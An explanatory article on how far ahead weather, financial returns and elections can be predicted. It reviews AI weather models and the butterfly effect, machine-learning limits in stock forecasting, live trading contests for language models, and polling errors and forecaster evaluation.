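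They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020, which was not in GraphCast's training data. They fitted each forecast over 14 days. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the original maps, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast over 32 days. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate at day 15 as ordinary ones at day 5. Their correlation with the observed departures from average stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant to day 33.

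No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the fitting used the weather of the following weeks. The experiment shows that GraphCast can reproduce a month of weather from some starting states, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find those states before the month is over. A standard correction wouldn't be enough, because most of each adjustment was specific to its date. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%.

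The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measured starting states, so they could have been correcting real errors or compensating for flaws in GraphCast. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error fell by at most 21%, at day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day, and some individual forecasts got worse. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models.

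If the adjustments had only corrected the starting state, they should have helped GraphCast and Pangu-Weather about equally. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from offsetting GraphCast's own errors. But the 21% may understate how much came from correcting the starting state, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting maps and doesn't use all the variables that Vonich and Hakim adjusted.

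Vonich and Hakim argue that such long forecasts would be hard to explain if small-scale errors erased large patterns within two weeks. They also note that the fitting procedure could adjust only about 1.6% as many values as it had to match. But fitting with hindsight can compensate for the butterfly effect. If a cluster of storms diverts the jet stream on day six, the procedure can adjust the starting maps so that GraphCast's jet stream shifts too, even though no measurement on day zero could have revealed the storms. The 33 days are therefore not an estimate of how far ahead someone could forecast using only the measurements available at the start.

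### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models may also be a poor guide to the limit because they lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig repeated their twin experiment with six of them. In Pangu-Weather and a larger model, Aurora, errors did not grow quickly at first. Each halving of the starting error extended the useful range of their forecasts by the same amount, as in the simple formula. If the atmosphere behaved this way, there would be no limit to how far ahead it could be predicted.

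GraphCast and some of the other models did show fast early error growth, and GraphCast's horizon levelled off at about 15 days. The cause was numerical noise, probably from rounding errors and other quirks of the graphics chips that run the models. This noise was spread evenly over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. They conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question, and cite Vonich and Hakim for the opposing view.

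Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four AI models built to produce a range of possible forecasts. These models also struggled to reproduce the fast early growth of small-scale errors. Both studies examined error growth in global forecasts from the same start date, 26 June 2021, when strong storms were occurring over North America.

Despite this flaw, AI models beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures at lead times of up to about two weeks. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the flaw and the accuracy have the same cause. The coarse-grained training data leave out small features and fast changes. ERA5 has no individual clouds, and many AI models learn from maps 6 or 24 hours apart. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of clouds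 on large patterns without simulating the clouds, so it avoids the fast-growing errors that come with simulating them.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small features. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. A network trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on all the detail, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere itself, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

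The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

Coarse-graining may not explain the whole drop. A network with 1-hour steps must run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors have more chances to build up. Pangu-Weather's designers meant the shorter steps only to fill the gaps between longer ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they are not claiming to have found the real butterfly effect in the 1-hour network. Its errors did not necessarily grow fastest where it was raining, and the network produced too much variation at the smallest scales. The toy atmosphere is better evidence for their explanation because they controlled the data each network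 received.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models quickly fail at this because friction and mixing erase details that a backward run would have to restore. But the AI model gave useful estimates of past weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. This suggests the model had learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

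If this explanation is right, GraphCast's month-long fitted forecasts are less surprising. In a twin test by Vonich and Hakim, GraphCast's errors grew at a steady rate after the first few days, without the rapid early growth that limits physics-based models. In a model like that, a more accurate starting state always extends the useful forecast. That may not be true of the real atmosphere, and in ordinary use AI models have not exceeded its limits. Pangu-Weather's 9.3 days are close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues reported for physics-based forecasts in 2019.

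### What remains predictable in weeks three to six

Beyond two weeks, forecasters predict averages over a week or more instead of the weather on a particular day. Lorenz explained in 1975 that this can work because sea-surface temperature influences the weather but changes more slowly. If a warm patch of ocean makes mild weeks more likely in some region and will still be there in a month, a forecaster can predict a milder week than usual without knowing which days will be mild.

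Averaging helps because it removes some of the day-to-day noise. Suppose the slow influences contribute a variance of 1 to a region's daily temperature and unpredictable weather contributes 9. The best possible forecast of a single day then has an R-squared of 10%. If the noise were independent from day to day, averaging over a week would divide its variance by seven and raise the best R-squared to 44%. Weather tends to persist for several days, so the actual gain is smaller. If a week contained only two days' worth of independent noise, the best R-squared would be 18%.

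Other slow influences include soil moisture and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves eastward around the tropics over several weeks. Sudden warmings high above the Arctic can also shift winter weather for weeks, often bringing cold to northern Europe. These influences vary in strength, so some months are more predictable than others.

Even forecasts of weekly averages have low accuracy several weeks ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based forecasts with the weather over two years. For weekly temperature on land, the average correlation was 0.35 in week three and 0.18 in week six, or an R-squared of roughly 12% and 3%. The paper's own AI model, which predicts a compressed summary of each week instead of every detail on the map, did worse in week three (0.29) but better in week six (0.23). The physics-based forecasts therefore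 had not reached the limit of predictability for week six, though neither system explained more than about 5% of the variation at that range.

ECMWF has built an AI model for this range, AIFS-SUBS. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2007–2011, years they had left out of its training data. Over weeks two to six, its probability forecasts were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based model. It usefully predicted the cloud and rain of the Madden–Julian Oscillation up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. Schloer and colleagues warn that five years contain few independent episodes, so the eight-day gain may not hold up.

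The clearest advantage of the AI model AIFS-SUBS is that one 46-day forecast uses about 200 times less energy than a run of the physics-based model, although AIFS-SUBS also has a coarser grid and represents 18 levels of the atmosphere instead of 137. Schloer and colleagues suggest using the saved energy to run about 1,000 forecasts at a time, which could give more accurate probabilities.

### Scores in the AI Weather Quest

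In 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead, submitting their predictions before the weather happens. For each location and week, they give the probability that the weather will fall into each of five bands, from lowest to highest, that have been equally common at that time of year. A forecaster who always gives each band 20% is using only climatology (the long-term record for the time of year) and has a skill score of 0. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than climatology scores below 0.

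*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won the first season, from September to November 2025. It came first for every target, ahead of 34 teams and the physics-based models of six weather centres. Its rain forecasts scored only 0.06 to 0.07, but all six centres' models scored below zero for rain, which means they did worse than the historical frequencies.

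The winning system started with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, learned from their past errors how to correct the probabilities, and blended in recent observations and climatology. In tests on 2016–2024, this kind of correction raised ECMWF's temperature scores, which started between 0.07 and 0.10, by 26–37%. This improved on the correction ECMWF already applied. Some of the error in weeks three and four was therefore avoidable, although it could easily have been mistaken for the effect of chaos.

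Over 29 weeks of the competition, a version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 scored slightly higher than ECMWF's physics-based model on average across the three variables, but the difference was too small to show which was better. The physics-based model did better on temperature, and the AI model was clearly better on rain in week three.

A score of 1 would require knowing every week's band with certainty, which chaos makes impossible. The highest achievable score is somewhere between the winning scores and 1, but the competition results are not enough to determine where. A score of 0.07 therefore does not mean that 93% of the possible improvement remains.

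### What human forecasters add

These comparisons measure AI against physics-based models or climatology, not against human experts. A meteorologist without a computer could not calculate the state of the global atmosphere ten days ahead, so in practice the "best human score" in weather is the score of software that people wrote, or of a forecaster using it.

Forecasters at weather services compare the output of several models, correct for errors they know from experience, such as a valley that always turns out colder than predicted, and decide when to issue warnings. The studies above show that AI can match or beat the physics-based models, but they do not measure how much forecasters add to the models' accuracy, so they do not show whether AI can beat an experienced forecaster who has all the models' output.

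Software can already correct some errors in AI forecasts. Global AI models tend to get the strength of tropical cyclones wrong, partly because of errors in their ERA5 training data. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, report that adding a small model recovered much of the missing skill in predicting maximum wind speed. They also note that AI forecasts still depend on physics-based models, which help produce both the training data and the estimate of the atmosphere's current state.

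AI models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes because their training data contain nothing similar. A forecaster who sees such an event developing could give the physics-based model more weight.

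## How competition limits prediction in financial markets

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of share prices change what they predict. Suppose a share costs $100 and many traders work out that it will be worth $110 next week. They buy it at once and keep buying until the price is close to $110. After that, the price will move mostly in response to news that nobody had when the traders bought.

An asset's price tomorrow is easy to predict to within a few percent, because it is usually that close to today's price. Forecasters in finance therefore try to predict returns, the percentage gain or loss from holding an asset over some period. Even predicting whether the price will rise or fall is hard, because today's price already reflects what other traders expect. A forecaster who predicts a company's profits accurately may still have no idea whether its shares will rise or fall if everyone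 else expects the same profits.

How accurately a fund can predict returns depends partly on what its competitors know. Satellite pictures of supermarket car parks may help the first fund that buys them to predict retailers' share prices, but they help little once every fund has them. By contrast, data from a new weather satellite stay useful however many forecasters use them.

US share prices show signs of this erosion. In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) simulated several trading strategies from 1970 to 2020. The strategies made most of their profits between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, and little after 2005. More competition would explain the decline, but the simulation cannot establish the cause.

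### Why some predictability survives

Competition can't remove every pattern, because looking for patterns costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), pointed out a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly efficient market. If prices reflected everything that research could reveal, traders couldn't earn back the cost of research, so they wouldn't do any. But then prices wouldn't reflect that information, and the first trader to do research would profit.

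In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of θ, which any trader can learn by paying a cost c, and ε, which nobody can learn. Traders who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. They can't work out θ exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in supply. As more traders pay for the information, the others can infer more of it from the price, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when the benefit of being informed equals the cost.

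For one version of the model, Grossman and Stiglitz calculated how much of the variation in θ the price fails to reveal:

unrevealed share = (exp(2ac) − 1) / n

Here, a measures the traders' dislike of risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5% of the variation unrevealed. Halving the cost of research cuts this to about 5.1%. AI that makes research cheaper should have the same effect, so it could make traders better informed and returns harder to predict.

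The amount of random supply does not appear in the formula. When there is more of it, the price reveals less of what informed traders know, so more traders pay for information until the price is as informative as before.

### How much of a return anyone can predict

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) compared many forecasting methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The methods predicted each stock's return over the next month from more than 900 signals, including recent price trends, trading volume and company size. The scores below are for months the methods had not trained on. A negative R-squared means a method's errors were larger than those of a simple benchmark forecast.

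| Method | Monthly R-squared for individual stocks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on three well-known signals | 0.16% |
| Ordinary regression on all 900+ signals | Far below zero |
| Regression that shrinks or drops weak signals | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the signals | 0.26–0.27% |
| Decision trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% |

Machine learning explained more than twice as much of the variation in individual stock returns as the three-signal regression, but still less than 0.5% of it. Trees and neural networks did better at forecasting the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with an R-squared of 1.08–1.80%. An index averages out much of the noise in individual stocks.

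Accuracy peaked at three hidden layers and fell in deeper networks. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data and the weak signal. Deeper networks do well in image recognition, where datasets are huge and signals are strong.

Newer AI models have not made stock returns much easier to predict. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tested six models, trained on large collections of data series from many fields, on forecasting the daily returns of five large US companies up to 20 business days ahead. They beat networks trained from scratch on eight of ten tasks. But only two pairings of a model and a stock (Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Google) beat the more important benchmark, a forecast of zero return every day, by a statistically significant margin. Five heavily traded companies are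 a small sample, and their returns are probably hard to predict because so many traders study them.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, says that the R-squared for returns rarely exceeds 5% in published work. Laguerre analyzed a simplified kind of neural network mathematically and found that it can beat a forecast of zero only if the designer shrinks its estimates enough. If the link between predictors and returns changes after training, the signal also has to be stronger for the network to beat that forecast. Competition causes such changes because traders weaken a pattern by using it.

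### What a small R-squared is worth

An R-squared below 1% can be valuable to an investor, though it would be useless for most other purposes. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, judge it against the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A higher ratio means more reward for the same risk. For US stocks since 1871, the annual ratio was 0.374 and the monthly ratio was 0.108.

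An investor without forecasts keeps a constant amount in stocks. With forecasts, the same investor can hold more when the expected return is high and less when it is low. If S is the Sharpe ratio without forecasts, the average return above the safe rate rises by the proportion

R² / (1 − R²) × (1 + S²) / S²

When R² and S² are both small, a forecast raises the average return by a proportion of roughly R² / S². One of Campbell and Thompson's forecasts, based on share prices relative to companies' average earnings over ten years, had a monthly R² of 0.43%. The square of the monthly Sharpe ratio, S², is 1.2%, so the forecast raised the average return by about 0.43 / 1.2, or 36%. For a moderately risk-averse investor, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Part of this gain is compensation for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs.

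By the same formula, a monthly R-squared of 20% would raise the average return more than twentyfold. Campbell and Thompson argue that investors should distrust results like that, since anyone who could predict so well would already be rich. This economic argument for a low ceiling on R-squared assumes that some trader could find the pattern and use it.

### Making many small bets

A trader with a small edge can also profit by using it many times. Take an even bet, which wins or loses one unit, and suppose the trader wins 51% of the time. Over 10,000 bets, the trader expects 5,100 wins and 4,900 losses, for a net gain of 200 units. The standard deviation of the total is

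2 × √(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 100

so the expected gain is two standard deviations above zero.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of ending with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 49% |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |

The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Investment managers call the result the fundamental law of active management: performance relative to risk equals skill (the correlation between forecasts and outcomes) times the square root of the number of independent bets. The trader's correlation is 0.02, so over 10,000 bets the ratio is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, as in the table.

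A correlation of 0.02 is an R-squared of 0.04%. The best models in Gu and colleagues' study reached 0.40%, a correlation of about 0.06. If every return were a gain or loss of the same size, a correlation of 0.06 would mean predicting the direction correctly about 53% of the time.

The bets must be independent. Suppose the 10,000 bets fall into 100 equal groups, such as banks or oil companies, and all the bets in a group win or lose together. The expected gain is still 200, but the standard deviation rises from 100 to 1,000. Trading costs matter even more. A cost of 0.02 units per bet would cancel the expected gain, and with a larger cost the trader would steadily lose money despite having real forecasting skill.

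Gu and colleagues simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest returns forecast by a neural network and betting against the tenth with the lowest. With holdings weighted by company size, this strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35. Using the forecasts to decide how much to hold in the S&P 500 gave a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index throughout. Some of the 1.35 may come from hindsight, because researchers had often identified the signals the network used by studying the same decades.

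### What traders could earn with perfect knowledge

Da and colleagues asked how much better traders could do if they didn't have to learn from noisy data. They studied alpha, the part of a stock's average return that is not a reward for known kinds of risk. A trader who knew every stock's alpha could buy the stocks with positive alphas and bet against those with negative ones, but real traders have to estimate alphas from past returns.

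The study used monthly US returns from 1965 to 2020, with about 4,100 stocks in an average month. It removed the part of returns linked to 27 characteristics, such as size, industry and recent price changes, then averaged what was left for each stock to estimate its alpha. Only 7.6% of the stocks had an alpha more than two standard errors from zero, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone, so alphas large enough to detect are rare.

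Da and colleagues' best trading method had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for three common alternatives. With perfect knowledge of the alphas, the ratio would have averaged 4.81.

A hypothetical example shows how the gap can be so wide. Suppose each of 4,000 stocks has an alpha of either plus or minus 0.2% a month, and its return also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 10%. A trader who knows the alphas has an edge of 0.02 standard deviations on each stock. Across all 4,000 stocks, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.02 × √4,000, or 1.26, which is equivalent to a yearly ratio of 4.4.

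Another trader has only five years of returns. Each stock's average over those 60 months has a standard error of 10% / √60, or 1.3%, more than six times the alpha, so it has the right sign only about 56% of the time. If this trader bets on each stock in proportion to its past average, the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.67. Twenty years of data would raise it to 1.3, but only if the alphas stayed the same throughout, which competition makes unlikely.

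In a lecture described in Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* (2023), Xiu referred to the joke about an economist who won't pick up a $100 bill because someone would surely have taken it already. Xiu said traders are instead looking for single dollars scattered all over the place, but many are fake, and traders can't tell which without more data than exist.

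Da and colleagues also tested strategies on more than 1,200 portfolios grouped by characteristics that earlier research had linked to returns. The best method had a Sharpe ratio of 1.71, which fell to 0.61 when they let it use each characteristic only after the year it was published. Either some of the published patterns were flukes, or traders weakened them by acting on the research.

These figures apply to strategies that trade monthly. Da and colleagues say they did not try to measure what high-frequency traders can earn, and they cite a deep-learning strategy that did much better over days and weeks. Some of its profits may have been payment for being ready to buy or sell whenever others wanted to trade, in addition to what it earned by forecasting.

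### Whether returns are more predictable than they look

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that a model can have a low R-squared even when much better prediction is possible. A model trained on too little data makes errors of its own, which can cancel out the benefit of a real pattern. The researchers calculate a minimum for those errors and use it to derive a lower bound on the R-squared of a forecaster who knows the true pattern.

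Many methods forecast with a weighted sum of past outcomes. For example, averaging the last four months gives each month a weight of one quarter. Every past outcome contains noise, so the forecast contains some too. The variance of the noise in the forecast equals the variance of the noise in one outcome times the sum of the squared weights. In the four-month example, that sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. Chen and colleagues call this sum, averaged over all the forecasts, the limits-to-learning gap, or L.

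If there were nothing to predict, a method with an L of 0.25 would have an R-squared of about −25%, because its forecasts would only add noise. A score of −5% would therefore be surprisingly good, since something predictable must have made up the difference. In general,

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

Chen, Kelly and Malamud's May 2026 slides, *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, use the same numbers as an example. The bound is (−0.05 + 0.25) / 1.25, or 16%, so a model that seems to have failed can be evidence of substantial predictability.

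They applied the formula to monthly US financial data, training on 1933–1989 and testing on 1990–2024. In the slides, the lower bound on the predictability of stock market returns is 6% or 20%, depending on how they transform the predictors. The best model they tried reached 3%. If the bounds are right, at least half of what is predictable in monthly market returns remains undiscovered, and perhaps more than four fifths.

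Some evidence supports the method. Across 14 financial series, the best models usually predicted better when the bound was higher, with a correlation of about 0.8. In simulations where the researchers knew the true predictability, the bound stayed below it once they allowed for sampling error.

But the formula assumes that the variance of the noise is constant. Suppose it was a fifth lower in the training years than in the test years. A model's forecasts would then contain less noise than expected, and the model would score better than −L even if there were nothing to predict. When L is large, the formula would give an R-squared of almost 20% when the true value was zero. Chen and colleagues rescale the data to prevent this, and the bound also held in their simulations of changing volatility. Still, no model has come close to the bound for market returns, so the formula is the only evidence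 that so much predictability exists. Kelly also works for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, and Malamud consults for it.

Campbell and Thompson argue that such predictability would be too profitable to be believable. Their argument is weaker here because traders can't compete away a pattern that none of them can find. Chen and colleagues, like Da and colleagues, think that perfect knowledge of the patterns would be worth far more than anyone can earn, and that the shortage of data keeps competition from eliminating the patterns.

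A forecaster who understood the market perfectly may therefore be able to predict returns much better than anyone can learn to from past returns alone. More computing power will not close that gap by itself, because the stock market produces only twelve new monthly returns a year. An AI system might narrow it by using other evidence, such as company reports or the history of other markets, to judge which patterns are plausible.

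### How human fund managers do

Investors as a group own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. An index fund, which holds shares in proportion to each company's total value, earns that return at very low cost. Investors who try to beat the market must therefore also average the market's return before costs. Because managers who pick shares charge more, these investors must on average fall behind index funds after costs.

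S&P Dow Jones Indices has repeatedly found that most US funds specializing in large companies trail the S&P 500 over ten years or more. An AI system that beats the average fund manager may therefore do no better than an index fund. Beating the market price is a harder test, since that price combines the judgments of many people and, increasingly, the predictions of their computers.

Some managers may still have real skill, but it takes many years to distinguish from luck. If a manager's average annual lead over the index is half the standard deviation of that lead from year to year, the expected total lead will take 16 years to reach two standard deviations of that total.

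### Live tests of AI traders

Investors usually test a strategy by running it on past prices. This doesn't work well for language models, because their training text may describe what happened next. Text written after March 2020, for example, includes reports of that month's market crash. Language models have to trade in live markets instead, and several organizations have set up contests for them (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

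The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 and the same instructions for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300.

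LiveTradeBench, a research project from 2025, tested 21 language models for 50 days on trading in US stocks and prediction markets. Models that ranked higher as general chatbots did not reliably trade better.

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes a currency-trading trial whose results the University of Hong Kong released in July 2026. AI agents from ten model families traded under identical conditions for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed earned the most, GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. Trading more often did not necessarily bring higher returns.

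These contests are too short to separate skill from luck. The last column below assumes a very good trader, with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, well over twice the long-run figure for US stocks.

| Test | Market | Models | Length | Chance that a very good trader loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season one | Cryptocurrencies | 6 | Just over 2 weeks | 42% |
| LiveTradeBench | US stocks, prediction markets | 21 | 50 days | 36% |
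| University of Hong Kong | Currencies | 10 families | 6 weeks | 37% |

A contest with several entrants also produces a winner even if none of them has any skill. If each account's return over the fortnight depended only on luck, with a standard deviation of 20%, the best of six would finish about 25% ahead on average. Qwen gained 22% in Alpha Arena. DeepSeek came second in that contest but was among the losers in Hong Kong. Qwen did well in both, but this is weak evidence of skill because the two trials covered different markets and probably used different versions of the model.

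The heavy losses in Alpha Arena are harder to explain by luck. But the models traded in the same market over the same days, so several may have lost money on the same price movements. Their six results are therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

Public contests may also miss the best AI traders. Anyone can use the models that entered, so many traders could copy any patterns the models find, and a firm whose AI had a real edge would have good reason to keep it secret. ThinkAdvisor notes that individuals or startups run many of the contests to launch other products, and suggests that the contests are brief because the models mostly lose money. Short contests make it hard to tell skill from luck, since even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years for the expected gain to reach two standard deviations.

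## How close races and polling errors limit election forecasts

The difficulty of predicting an election depends mostly on how close it is. The winner is usually easy to predict when one candidate leads by 20 points, but nobody can reliably call a race in which the candidates are level. Polls help forecasters judge how close a race is, but they contain errors, and in a close race a small error can put the wrong candidate ahead.

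### How a lead becomes a probability

Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in the polls, and the standard error of that lead is 4 points, meaning that such leads typically miss the final margin by about 4 points. The candidate loses only if the polls overstate the lead by more than 2 points, which is half a standard error. If polling errors follow a bell curve, the leader wins 69% of the time.

| Lead in the polls | Chance that the leader wins | Best achievable Brier score |
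|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 points | 69% | 0.21 |
| 4 points | 84% | 0.13 |
| 8 points | 98% | 0.02 |
| 12 points | 99.9% | 0.001 |

If a candidate leads by 2 points and the best possible analysis of the polls leaves a standard error of 4 points, the candidate has a 69% chance of winning, and further analysis of the same polls can't make the forecast more certain. New information could. For example, if a better source cut the standard error to 2 points and still showed a 2-point lead, the candidate's chance would rise to 84%.

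Political polarization has made US elections both easier and harder to predict. More people vote for the same party every time, so results swing less. But the parties are also more evenly matched, so more of the important contests are close.

### How far polls miss

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 US polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014.

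Pollsters usually report a margin of error of about 3.5 points for a sample of 800 people. This means that a poll should fall within 3.5 points of the true figure 95% of the time if random sampling is the only source of error. That margin implies a typical error of about 1.8 points, but the actual typical error was about twice as large, at 3.5 points.

| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
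| Typical error expected from random sampling | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Actual typical error | 3.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Polls whose 95% range contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average error shared by all polls of a race | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

These figures are for one candidate's share of the two-party vote. The error in the lead is twice as large, because every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

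The extra error arises partly because some groups are hard to reach, more than 90% of the people contacted don't respond, and pollsters have to guess which respondents will vote. Voters can also change their minds after a poll, but this was probably not the main problem, because Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls taken a month before an election were about as accurate as those taken a week before.

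### Why averaging doesn't remove shared errors

Averaging many polls removes only the errors that differ from poll to poll. If s is the typical size of the error that all polls share, and v is the typical size of each poll's own error, the typical error of an average of n polls is

√(s² + v² / n)

Suppose the error that all polls share and the error that varies from poll to poll are both typically 2.5 points. One poll then has a typical error of 3.5 points, an average of four polls has 2.8, and an average of 25 has 2.55. Averaging more polls can't bring the error below the shared 2.5 points. If each poll's 3.5-point error were instead independent of the others, averaging 25 polls would cut it to 0.7.

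Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a shared error of about 2.5 points for Senate and governor races, which makes the lead uncertain by about 5 points. For presidential races, the lead is uncertain by about 3 points. The 4-point standard error in the earlier example lies between these two figures.

Polls of different races can also share errors. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points in each of three states and needs to win only one of them. With a standard error of 4 points, the chance of losing any one state is 16%. The chance of losing all three is 0.4% if the errors are independent, but 16% if all three states have the same error.

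In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points nationally but won nearly all the key swing states. The New York Times had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85% the day before. Another forecaster, who had put it at 98%, later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the public is at best a disservice.

### What a better forecaster could remove

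Some errors in election forecasts are avoidable. A forecaster who treats polling errors in different states as independent will be overconfident, and modelling the shared errors fixes that. Undecided voters are another source of error. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) examined presidential elections from 2004 to 2016 and found that splitting these voters evenly between the candidates, or in proportion to their existing support, was inadequate.

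Forecasters can also use "fundamentals", such as economic growth and how the party in power has performed. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compared the average fundamentals forecast with forecasts based on polls. Over the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020, the average errors in the two-party vote were nearly the same, at 1.0 points for fundamentals and 0.9 for polls. Ignoring fundamentals therefore probably wastes information, especially months before a vote.

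Correcting for past polling errors is risky because the direction of the error can change. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) estimates that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. In the November 2026 midterms, polls understated it. Polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and they won by about 14. Morris (2026), a pollster and forecaster, calculates that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average across the national vote and individual races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998.

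Morris blames most of the 2026 error on pollsters' models of who was likely to vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, also notes that polls had consistently found Democrats more likely to turn out. The journalist Neal Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, raises the possibility that earlier corrections contributed to the error. Rothschild reports that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 adjusted their samples by party or past vote, a common way to correct for having too few Republicans.

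The surveys therefore contained a useful clue, but it wouldn't have let forecasters avoid the whole error, because nobody could be sure before the election that people's stated intentions would predict turnout better than their voting history. A forecaster with perfect judgment would have given some weight to both and stated a wide range. The polling firm AtlasIntel had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points in its final poll and had also been unusually accurate in 2024. That record may reflect skill, but with so many pollsters, a few will come close twice by luck.

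Other errors are impossible for any forecaster to avoid. Someone who decides on election day whether to vote, or whom to vote for, may be unable to give a pollster a reliable answer the week before. A scandal or a storm can also change turnout after the last forecast. Errors common to all polls are irreducible for a forecaster who has only the polls, but other evidence, such as early voting records, might reveal part of them.

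### How many elections it takes to rank forecasters

The trading contests were too short to separate skill from luck, and presidential elections are a much slower test because they produce only one result every four years. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners correctly than someone who flips a coin.

| Forecaster's true accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
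|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

It takes even longer to tell two good forecasters apart. Grimmer and colleagues imagined a series of elections in which the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster who says 89% each time would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 85%.

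The wait is so long because a small error barely changes the Brier score. The rival's error worsens its score by an average of 0.0016 per election. The perfect forecaster beats the rival by 0.0104 when the favourite wins and trails by 0.0696 when the favourite loses. The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.025, or 16 times its average.

An AI system could therefore be better than every human at forecasting presidential elections, but it could take decades or even centuries of results to show this. If a company falsely claimed that its system had this skill, disproving the claim from election results would take just as long.

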